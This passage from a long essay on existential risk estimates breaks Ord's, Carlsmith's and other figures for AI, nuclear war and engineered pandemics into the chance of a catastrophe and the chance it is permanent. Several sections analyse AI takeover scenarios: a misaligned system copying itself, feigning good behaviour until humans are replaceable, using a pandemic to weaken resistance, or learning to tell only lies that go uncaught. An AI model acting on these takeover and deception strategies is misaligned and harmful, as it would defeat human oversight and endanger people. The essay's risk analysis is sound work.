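Some of the omitted disasters would be easier to recover from than a hostile takeover. People could still switch off a system that had made a terrible mistake while trying to obey them. For such disasters, p and q would again be separate quantities, as they are for nuclear war.

### Dividing the hundredfold gap

It would be useful to know how much of the hundredfold gap between Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war exists because an AI catastrophe is more likely, and how much because it is harder to recover from. His own numbers give several answers, depending on which event we choose as the dividing point:

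| Event for AI | Event for nuclear weapons | Ratio of the chances of the event | Ratio of the chances of permanent loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control | Full-scale war | 10% / 5% = 2 | 100% / 2% = 50 |
| Superhuman AI arrives | Full-scale war | 50% / 5% = 10 | 20% / 2% = 10 |
| Superhuman AI arrives | Nuclear weapons exist | 50% / 100% = 0.5 | 20% / 0.1% = 200 |

The two ratios in each row multiply to 100. In the first row, AI ranks higher almost entirely because an AI catastrophe is more likely to be permanent. In the second, likelihood and permanence contribute equally. Someone could quote either row to explain why AI is more dangerous without misreporting Ord.

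The second row compares the invention of AI with the use of nuclear weapons, which are different kinds of event. Nuclear weapons already exist, so the event equivalent to AI's invention is certain. The third row uses that event instead. AI is then half as likely to arrive but, if it does, 200 times as likely to lead to permanent loss over the century. However, the 0.1 percent in that row is Ord's whole nuclear estimate, which includes the chance of war, so we can learn little from it about recovery.

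Loss of control is the closest match to a full-scale war, since both are disasters in themselves. But its 100 percent comes from a definition, while the 2 percent for nuclear war is a judgement about what survivors could do. The 20 percent in the second row is also a judgement, but it combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that the disaster is permanent. Ord never published the figure needed for a fair comparison, the chance that humanity would fail to recover from an AI disaster as recognisable as a nuclear war.

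His figures do set limits on that number. The chance of any event is at most 100 percent, so if every existential AI catastrophe passes through the chosen event, its q must be at least 10 percent. If the event also requires a machine more intelligent than humanity, p is at most 50 percent and q is at least 20 percent. If Ord's 1 in 10 is right, the chosen event is therefore at least 5 times as likely to be permanent as a full-scale nuclear war, and perhaps as much as 50 times. This wide range is only as reliable as the 1 in 10.

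### What Ord has said since 2020

In his talk of February 2024, Ord repeated the 1 in 10 and called the changes since his book mixed. Most of the changes he described affect the 20 percent. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents, trained to defeat an opponent and given no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them. These models are not inherently agents, so the takeover story in his book no longer applied directly, although he expected people to build powerful agents from them. They are also trained on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about how people judge each other. He thought the difficulty had moved from teaching AI about human values to making it care about them.

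However, the largest technology companies had begun to race each other, and Ord feared this would lead to riskier releases and make it harder for laboratories to stop. He thought it was an improvement that governments had started to take the danger seriously. He did not say how these developments affected the 20 percent.

In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defined this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. In the interview transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he gave a 10 percent chance that it arrives within roughly 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than roughly 100. This implies about a 90 percent chance of arrival within a century, compared with the 50 percent he gave in 2020.

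If the chance of losing control were still 20 percent, r would now be 0.90 × 0.20, or 18 percent. That might not change Ord's table, because 18 percent is still closer to 1 in 10 than to any other power of ten. If r were still 10 percent, the chance of losing control after transformative AI arrives would have fallen to about 11 percent. Both calculations combine statements made years apart, and transformative AI may not be exactly the same as the "something more intelligent than humanity" in the earlier interview.

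Ord's 2026 comments on the danger after advanced AI arrives again gave reasons for both less and more concern. He thought it would be somewhat safer for AI systems to take over AI research gradually than to improve themselves in the sudden, fully automated way people once imagined, because humans could watch and correct the process. He considered it extraordinarily lucky that current systems mostly reason in readable English. But faster progress could outpace safety work, and a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the successors it helped build.

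He also argued in that interview that even a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction would amount to 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War. He used the 1 in 100 to show that even a small risk could justify an enormous effort, not to replace his estimate of 1 in 10. His language about permanence was much the same as in 2020. He warned against condemning all future generations to live under superintelligent machines.

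## Whether other AI estimates assume that the loss is permanent

Ord's 1 in 10 for AI counts only permanent losses, so it can't tell us how often people would recover from an AI disaster. An estimate with more steps comes closer. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and destroy its potential. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had a particular kind of system in mind. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power would help with them. He set out six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

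| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance that all so far are true | Chance of existential catastrophe if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
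| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The first column of figures is Carlsmith's. The second gives their running product, and the third divides the final 5.1 percent by each running product. Carlsmith rounded the final figure to about 5 percent and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without saying which premises had changed.

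### What the 95 percent measures

The word "permanently" is in the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, so the sixth and last premise is not a non-recovery probability. It can look like one because it is the step from a disaster to an existential catastrophe. But by then people have already lost power for good, and the only open question is how bad that is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument at the same point, with permanent disempowerment as one claim and existential catastrophe as the next.

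Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about the 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that AI systems would create a good future without us. Some people expect all highly intelligent minds to arrive at similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right, but Carlsmith thinks that is a bad reason. If someone programmed an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win. He found other reasons for hope harder to assess, such as the chance that the AI systems would be happy or share some of our values.

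Someone more hopeful about such a future would get a much lower total:

| Chance that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Total from the 2021 premises | Total from the 2022 revision, if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.1% | Over 10% |
| 50% | 2.7% | Over 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | Over 1% |

The last row implies that AI systems that took power against our wishes would preserve most of the future's value nine times out of ten.

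Lowering the 95 percent to allow for people regaining control would count recovery twice, because the 40 percent for the fifth premise should already allow for it. That 40 percent could, for example, combine a 50 percent chance that people lose power with an 80 percent chance that they then never regain it, but Carlsmith did not publish such a split.

### Carlsmith's q after a trillion dollars of damage

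The fourth premise lets us approximate p and q more closely. If the threshold is a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems seeking power, p is 13.5 percent and the implied q is 38 percent (40 percent times 95 percent).

That is a very high q for such a low threshold. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed a threshold ten times as high, $10 trillion, for a global catastrophe. A full-scale nuclear war would do far more damage than any of these, and Ord thinks the loss would be permanent in only 2 percent of cases.

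Carlsmith's q is high because the trillion dollars of damage would be a sign that people had deployed power-seeking systems and had not stopped them in time, rather than the cause of the permanent loss. Survivors of a nuclear war deal with its effects after it has ended, but in Carlsmith's scenario the cause of the damage would still be active. The 38 percent is therefore mostly the chance that the damage gets worse, and much less the chance that people fail to rebuild.

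The detail available in an estimate depends on how its author groups the steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The last is that AI systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". The total is still about 5 percent, but neither the 95 nor the 38 percent can be calculated from the short version. A reader who saw only that version would have to class it with Ord's estimate.

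### Ranges in place of single figures

Carlsmith's six numbers don't show how unsure he was of each. When he used low or high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also drew the probabilities at random from ranges, which narrowed the results a little, but he warned that this method missed some of the connections between premises.

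An invented example shows why those connections matter. Suppose the third and fifth premises, which Carlsmith puts at 40 percent, are each equally likely to deserve 10 percent or 70 percent, and the other four stay as they are. If the two premises are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| Third premise | Fifth premise | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 15.7% |
| 70% | 10% | 2.2% |
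| 10% | 70% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |

The average is still 5.1 percent, but three of the four cases are well below it. Someone who reasons this way could conclude that the risk is probably low and that one dangerous possibility raises the average.

But if both premises are high together or low together, the two middle cases disappear and the average rises to 8 percent. This is the main objection to pooling many people's answers one premise at a time. Pooling this way multiplies a pessimist's answer to one question by an optimist's answer to another, which produces combinations that nobody believes, and most of the resulting totals are low. It is safer to multiply each person's own answers first and then average the products. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises probably rise and fall together, since both depend on how well people respond when AI systems misbehave.

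Carlsmith also mentions a worry that long lists of premises make the total probability too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Adding a separate premise about whether people ever regain control could lower the estimate in this way. But a short list can obscure how many things have to go wrong, so leaving recovery out may make the estimate too high.

### What AI researchers answered

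Surveys usually put permanence into the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the views of 2,778 AI researchers who answered in 2023. Many of them received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), prints in full:

| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Share answering more than 10% |
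|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The words "similarly permanent" exclude a loss of power that people later reversed, and the answers don't show how often the researchers expect such reversals. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how many deaths the researchers had in mind.

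The medians are not very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large enough that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the estimate doubles when the wording changes slightly, it can't support fine distinctions about permanence.

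Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that this kind of wording encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. In another question in the survey, which partly tests this objection, participants had to assume that AI would eventually outperform people at every task and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the first question in the table. The mean was lower even though participants had to assume that the AI would be built. The objection therefore seems to apply somewhat to the highest answers and little to the typical one.

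The choice of respondents can make a larger difference than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard University event an adapted version of the first question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to the changed wording and more than two years of AI progress.

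The 2023 results appear to be the latest in print, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon". New results might not differ much, since the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates researchers gave for something like human-level AI became 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question. These findings can be consistent, because an earlier arrival makes AI more urgent but not necessarily more dangerous.

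### Takeover, mass death and a ruined future

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave separate estimates for outcomes that most people combine. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and roughly even odds that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future.

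The first two figures are each less than half of the last, so Christiano must think that most irreversible losses would happen without an AI takeover and that most would leave the majority of people alive for at least ten years. Quoting only his 20 or 22 percent therefore leaves out more than half of the probability he gives to irreversible loss.

Only the last figure is defined as a permanent loss. In a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Christiano describes a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care a lot about helping us. People might survive it, and the future might not be terrible, but humanity would have given up control of its destiny. He expects the result to be pretty bad on average. This description doesn't include the chance that people would regain control. The 20 percent is an event probability, the chance that most people die, and he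 gave no q for it.

Aird also lists an earlier figure from Christiano, a 2019 guess that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. Christiano called it "kind of a random number". It is an expected loss, like Denkenberger's figures for nuclear war. The move from 10 percent to roughly even odds does not imply a fivefold rise in his estimate of the risk, because the two figures measure different things.

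Most estimates stop at AI takeover, but Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) starts by assuming that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. It then puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent and estimates that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die.

The estimate is well below 100 percent because keeping people alive would take so little time and so few resources. Redwood Research guesses that sparing humanity would delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore be enough for them to spare people. The notes give an 85 percent chance that the systems would have such a preference, or would have outside reasons to act as if they did. Industrial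 expansion then accounts for about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, a direct motive to kill people for about 4, and the takeover itself for about 5.

These are rough guesses, as stated in the notes. A reader replied that the chance of an AI caring about humans even a little was at most 10 to 15 percent, arguing that developers who could instil any real concern for them would probably also have prevented the takeover. With that estimate, extinction would become much more likely than not.

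The 25 percent is a value of q only if extinction is the only outcome that counts as an existential catastrophe. Redwood Research expects people to be disempowered whether or not they survive, and the future to be much less good. If that also counts as an existential catastrophe, q after a takeover is close to 100 percent, provided the AI systems keep their power. Applying the 25 percent to Carlsmith's 5.4 percent for permanent disempowerment gives 1.4 percentage points for extinction and 4 for survival without power. Applying it to Ord's 1 in 10 for AI gives 2.5 percent for extinction alone, which is 25 times his total estimate for nuclear war.

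Public warnings in September 2026 returned to combined events. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without more robust alignment. He adds that most people "could die" if that happens, again treating death as a possible result of losing control rather than part of it. By contrast, Evan Hubinger's figure in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) concerns extinction alone, from which nobody can recover.

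### Which estimates include permanence

Older estimates vary just as much. Aird lists about 5 percent from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, for existential catastrophe through AI working against humans, and 0.05 percent from James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, for one route to existential catastrophe. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave 50 percent for existential catastrophe from AI. Stuart Armstrong gave 33, 40 or 50 percent for humanity not surviving AI, but Aird could not tell whether this meant only extinction. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* adds 0.4 percent from Ben Garfinkel, for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

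| Estimate | Event | Figure | Is permanence part of the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe, given $1 trillion of damage | 38% (implied) | No, the figure is the chance of it |
| Redwood Research | Extinction, given takeover | 25% | No, the figure is the chance of it, for extinction only |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10% | Yes |
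| Christiano | Irreversibly bad future | About 50% | Yes |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% | Yes |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% | Yes |
| Shah | Existential catastrophe | 5% | Yes |
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe | 0.05% | Yes |
| Shlegeris | Existential catastrophe | 50% | Yes |
| Garfinkel | Existential catastrophe | 0.4% | Yes |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 22% | Unclear |
| Christiano | Death of most people | 20% | No, and he gives no chance of it |
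| Armstrong | Humanity does not survive AI | 33% to 50% | Unclear |
| AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | Unclear |

The estimates that include permanence range from 0.05 to 50 percent, a factor of 1000. Different views about recovery probably explain little of this range. If one person thought every AI takeover would be permanent and another thought only one in ten would be, that disagreement would account for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from disagreement about how likely a takeover is.

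### An opponent that can prevent recovery

The best reason to think a takeover would be permanent is that the cause of the disaster would still be there. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that wanted to keep its power would resist anyone who tried to take it back. It might have copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. In a war, it would not need food or clean air, biological weapons would not harm it, and it might have no territory for its enemies to threaten.

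A takeover would also be evidence that humanity's institutions were weak, which may make recovery less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. Suppose humanity is equally likely to have strong or weak institutions. Strong ones allow a takeover 1 percent of the time and reverse half of them, while weak ones allow a takeover 20 percent of the time and reverse 5 percent of them. Weak institutions would then account for 20 of every 21 takeovers, so people would reverse only about 7 percent of takeovers, compared with about 28 percent if we simply averaged the two reversal rates.

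Carlsmith gives several reasons not to assume that a misaligned AI would be unbeatable. An AI can be better than humans at many things without being able to do everything, and a system that seeks power will not necessarily get it or keep it. People would have other AI systems on their side, and rival misaligned systems might hinder each other. The world's infrastructure also suits humans better than machines. As a last resort, people could shut down the internet or destroy every computer. That would also be a disaster, but more like the ones Ord and Rodriguez expect humanity to recover from.

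The last resort would work only while people still controlled enough of the world to use it. Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which humans share power with systems they can't remove, but he doubts it would be stable. Systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep gaining power and plenty of time to do it.

People who doubt that AI systems will seek power have less reason to accept the argument from an opponent. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance. That answer is well short of "unlikely", but it suggests that many researchers do not assume a determined opponent.

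### Early failures and dependence on people

A system might fail early, while people can still stop it. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems tend to seek power, weaker ones will do so first, in ways that people notice and correct. Each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. He mentions nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents, and human cloning, which people have largely avoided for ethical reasons.

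Carlsmith does not think such warnings would be enough alone. Developers might correct the behaviour without correcting the goal behind it, so a system penalised for lying might learn to tell only the lies they wouldn't catch. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so incidents could become rarer while the danger rose. Some developers might also go ahead despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when Carlsmith wrote.

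Early failures lower q only if they are large enough to count as catastrophes. If people stop a system before it does serious damage, the incident is below that threshold and doesn't affect q, though it may lower p. If they stop it after a trillion dollars of damage, it counts as a catastrophe that humanity recovered from.

AI systems would also need people for a while. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, research needs laboratories and workers, and large projects are hard to hide. A system that destroyed the economy supplying its electricity and spare parts might stop working soon afterward.

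But a system that understood this could wait, getting people to work for it, as in Ord's takeover story, and behaving well until robots had replaced enough of them. Redwood Research suggests that a system might avoid killing people partly to keep human allies during the transition. The notes also suggest that weaker systems might kill more people, because they would have more trouble securing their position any other way. The takeovers easiest to reverse could therefore be the deadliest, which makes the number of deaths a poor guide to q.

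Control could also pass to AI gradually, without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still overrule the systems, replace them and change the arrangement. A slow loss of control leaves people more time to reverse it than a sudden one, but it might never produce the kind of disaster that persuades them to act.

### Disasters that leave no opponent

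Some AI disasters would not involve a power-seeking system. A person could use AI to design a disease, or many essential services could depend on the same faulty model and fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse of systems with little autonomy can do severe harm. Nothing would be working afterwards to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

The chance of recovery would then depend on the same things as after a nuclear war: how many people survived, where they lived, and whether they could feed themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, given how widely people are spread and how different their circumstances are. For disasters of this kind, there is no obvious reason to give AI a much higher q than other hazards.

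However, the cause of death alone does not show whether an opponent remains. Redwood Research mentions that a rogue AI might find a pandemic useful during a takeover. Humanity would probably survive a disease that killed half of all people if a terrorist had released it and then died of it, but the situation would be much worse if an AI system had released it to weaken resistance and was still active.

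To see how these cases combine, take an invented set of AI disasters, all above the same threshold:

| Type of disaster | Share of disasters | Chance that the loss is permanent | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system causes great damage before people stop it | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Disease or infrastructure failure with no opponent left | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| AI takeover | 15% | 95% | 14.25% |

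Here q is 14.8 percent, and takeovers account for almost all of it. If only half of takeovers were permanent, q would fall to 8.1 percent. If takeovers made up 1 percent of the disasters instead of 15, with the difference added to the first row, q would fall to 1.5 percent, slightly below Ord's figure for a full-scale nuclear war. Someone could therefore believe that AI takeovers are almost always permanent and still think most AI catastrophes are survivable.

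## Engineered pandemics: Ord's 1 in 30 and the lower estimates

Ord explained how he split his figures for nuclear war and AI, but he published no split for engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. We can only work out which pairs of p and q would give that total:

| Chance of a civilization-threatening engineered pandemic (p) | q needed for 1 in 30 |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 100% |
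| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 3.3% |

If such a pandemic were as likely as Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is (5 percent), humanity would have to fail to recover from 2 in 3 of them, compared with 1 in 50 nuclear wars. Even if p were 100 percent, q would be 3.3 percent, which is still above Ord's 2 percent for nuclear war. And p must be at least 3.3 percent, because q can't exceed 100 percent. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biosecurity expert in a 2022 tournament gave a slightly lower probability, 3 percent, to any catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, permanent or not.

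A q of 33 or 67 percent looks very high for a disease. A pandemic leaves farms, machines and the climate intact, and Rodriguez thinks that in those conditions at least 99.999 percent of people would have to die before extinction became more likely than not. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite losses to European diseases in North America of 86 percent among the Massachusett and 98 percent among the Western Abenaki. But a worldwide loss of 98 percent would leave about 160 million people. For q to be as high as a third, many of these pandemics would have to kill practically everyone, or the survivors would have to be much worse at rebuilding than Rodriguez expects.

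### Why Ord ranks engineered pandemics above natural ones

Ord's 1 in 30 is 333 times his figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from any natural hazard, including pandemics, is likely to be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that total natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, based on the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

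No such limit exists for engineered pandemics, but that alone doesn't make their risk high. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he thinks it is high mainly because someone may be aiming at total destruction. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, but a person designing a disease may want to kill as many people as possible.

Ord discussed three sources of engineered pandemics. Scientists sometimes make diseases more dangerous to study them, but he thinks this contributes little to the risk because the results are not very different from natural diseases. Governments have turned diseases into weapons and have far more resources than anyone else, though they would normally want their own people to survive. Small groups that want to kill everyone have the fewest resources, but Ord guesses that they account for more of the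 risk over the century than governments do. As biotechnology becomes easier to use, the number of people able to attempt an attack could grow by a factor of thousands or millions, which makes it more likely that one of them will have this very rare motive.

Easier technology raises p, and an intention to kill everyone raises q. A rough comparison with natural pandemics suggests that Ord's figures require a much higher q for engineered ones. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed 5 to 14 percent of the world's population, and that the diseases Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed about 10 percent. Two pandemics of roughly that size in seven centuries suggest a p of about 25 percent per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics then implies a q of 1 in 2,500. Engineered pandemics of that size could be at most four times as likely, because p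 cannot exceed 100 percent, so Ord's 1 in 30 requires a q at least 83 times higher. If modern medicine has cut the natural p to 2.5 percent, that minimum falls to about 8 times.

Suppose some engineered pandemics are attempts to kill everyone, half of these attempts succeed, and all other engineered pandemics have a q of 2 percent. To give Ord's total, the attempts would have to make up about a tenth of engineered pandemics if p is 50 percent, and about two thirds if p is 10 percent. No past attempt came anywhere near success, so either combination would require attackers to become much more capable later this century.

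### Evidence that Ord withheld

Wiblin asked Ord how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, and Ord answered, "Quite a lot." He worried about people who argue in public that no disease could kill everyone and ask how an attacker would get around the obstacles, because a good reply could be dangerous. But he also said nobody should simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things.

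This kind of secrecy probably makes the public debate more reassuring than it should be, because people publish obstacles to extinction but keep quiet about ways around them. It is reasonable to adjust for this, but outsiders cannot know by how much. The withheld evidence might justify 1 in 30 or only 1 in 300.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) reviews the published part of Ord's case and finds mostly facts that sceptics also accept. For instance, Ord discusses accidents in laboratories that make diseases more dangerous. A thousand-page report on that research, commissioned by the US government, models no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths and does not mention existential risk. Ord also suggests that a state could create a disease that threatens all of humanity as a deterrent. Thorstad thinks this needs a much fuller argument, since nuclear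 weapons already provide a more targeted deterrent.

They also disagree about motive. Ord's best example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind several chemical attacks in the 1990s. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the cult's aims the same way, but Thorstad says the research record clearly contradicts them. Motive affects q because a group that hopes to rule or repopulate the world afterwards needs survivors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also mention R.I.S.E., a group that wanted to destroy most of humanity, which would probably leave enough people to rebuild.

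Some of Thorstad's criticisms are weaker. He argues that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe in 10,000 repeats of the Covid-19 pandemic. A reader correctly replied that the relevant repeats are of natural pandemics in general, some of which would be far deadlier. The value of q for natural pandemics depends mainly on the worst of them. The reader also objected, fairly, that we can infer little about the dangers of amateur biology in 2085 from a lack of evidence about them in 2023. But this means that much of Ord's 1 in 30 depends on technology nobody can examine yet.

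### Three estimates from 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing extinction from biological weapons would be a good use of money. They took one estimate of the risk from a survey and calculated two others from deliberately cautious assumptions, to see whether prevention would be worthwhile even if the risk was small. The calculated figures are therefore not their best guesses about the risk over the coming century.

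Respondents to the survey, held at a 2008 conference in Oxford, gave a median chance of 2 percent that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. This is close to Ord's figure, but it isn't split into p and q.

One of the calculations covers pandemics that start with research on dangerous diseases. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that accidents in American laboratories have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential, including through the permanent collapse of civilization:

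0.00016 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, and 0.008 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

Over a century, the range is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Aird's database gives 8 × 10⁻⁵ as the top of the yearly range, which is a hundred times too high.

The other calculation uses a power law, a curve on which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size grows tenfold. Earlier research on attacks with chemical and biological weapons had found an exponent of about 0.5, so the chance that an attack kills more than N people is

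N^(−0.5), or 1 divided by the square root of N.

On this curve, attacks become about 3 times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, and 1 attack in 71,000 kills more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction through the breakdown of society or other after-effects. This gives an annual extinction probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

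They applied the same method to wars, using an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed more than 5 billion people and, as before, that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, for a total of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

| Estimate | Threshold event | p per century | q | r per century | Ord's 1 in 30 is higher by a factor of |
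|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | None | Not given | Not given | 2% (by 2100) | 1.7 |
| Research | Global pandemic | 1.6% to 55% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | 21,000 to 420 |
| Terrorism | Over 5 billion deaths | 0.14% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7,100 | 240 |
| Biological warfare | Over 5 billion deaths | 0.05% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 670 |
| Terrorism and warfare together | Over 5 billion deaths | 0.19% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,300 | 175 |

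The research estimate is poor evidence against Ord, because it covers the source he thinks contributes least. At its highest p of 55 percent, q would have to be about 6 percent to reach 1 in 30. That is 600 times the 1 in 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, which they call "somewhat arbitrary" and offer no data for.

Their two values of q, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, differ by a factor of 1,000 because one threshold is far more extreme, but they still aren't very consistent. Gryphon Scientific thought that a pandemic caused by a laboratory escape could kill 4 million to 80 million people. On the curve for terrorism, an event that kills at least 4 million has about a 3 percent chance of killing more than 5 billion. If a tenth of those catastrophes end in extinction, q for a laboratory pandemic is about 1 in 350, roughly 28 times the figure in the research estimate.

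### Why the power law is fragile

The calculation for terrorism extends the curve from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one with 5 billion deaths. A small error in the exponent grows with every tenfold step along the way:

| Exponent | Chance that an attack kills over 5 billion | r per century from terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
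| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 760 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes r by a factor of about 9. An exponent of 0.26 would nearly reproduce Ord's estimate, but attacks ten times as deadly would then be only 1.8 times rarer.

The assumed number of attacks is probably too high for this curve, which covers only attacks that kill at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, based on a record that includes hoaxes and threats. Gryphon Scientific's report lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone. It also lists 24 biological crimes, which caused one death in total. If one or two attacks in 40 years are deadly, the result for terrorism falls by a factor of 20 to 40.

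The curve also has no upper limit. It implies that 85 percent of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than 7 billion, which was roughly the world's population when Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote. Taken literally, this means that most of these attacks would kill everyone, and q would be 85 percent instead of 10. The 10 percent is a judgement that doesn't come from the data on attacks.

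A more basic problem is that small and large attacks kill people in different ways. Most recorded attacks harmed only the people they reached directly, whereas a pandemic grows as people infect each other. The frequency of small attacks may therefore be very weak evidence of the frequency of pandemics.

Thorstad notes that even the highest published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below Ord's. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their calculations leave out the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons. Ord's estimate depends largely on that technology. The power law is better read as a rough guess at the risk if attackers were no more capable than in the past.

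### Fodor's five steps and Bradshaw's reply

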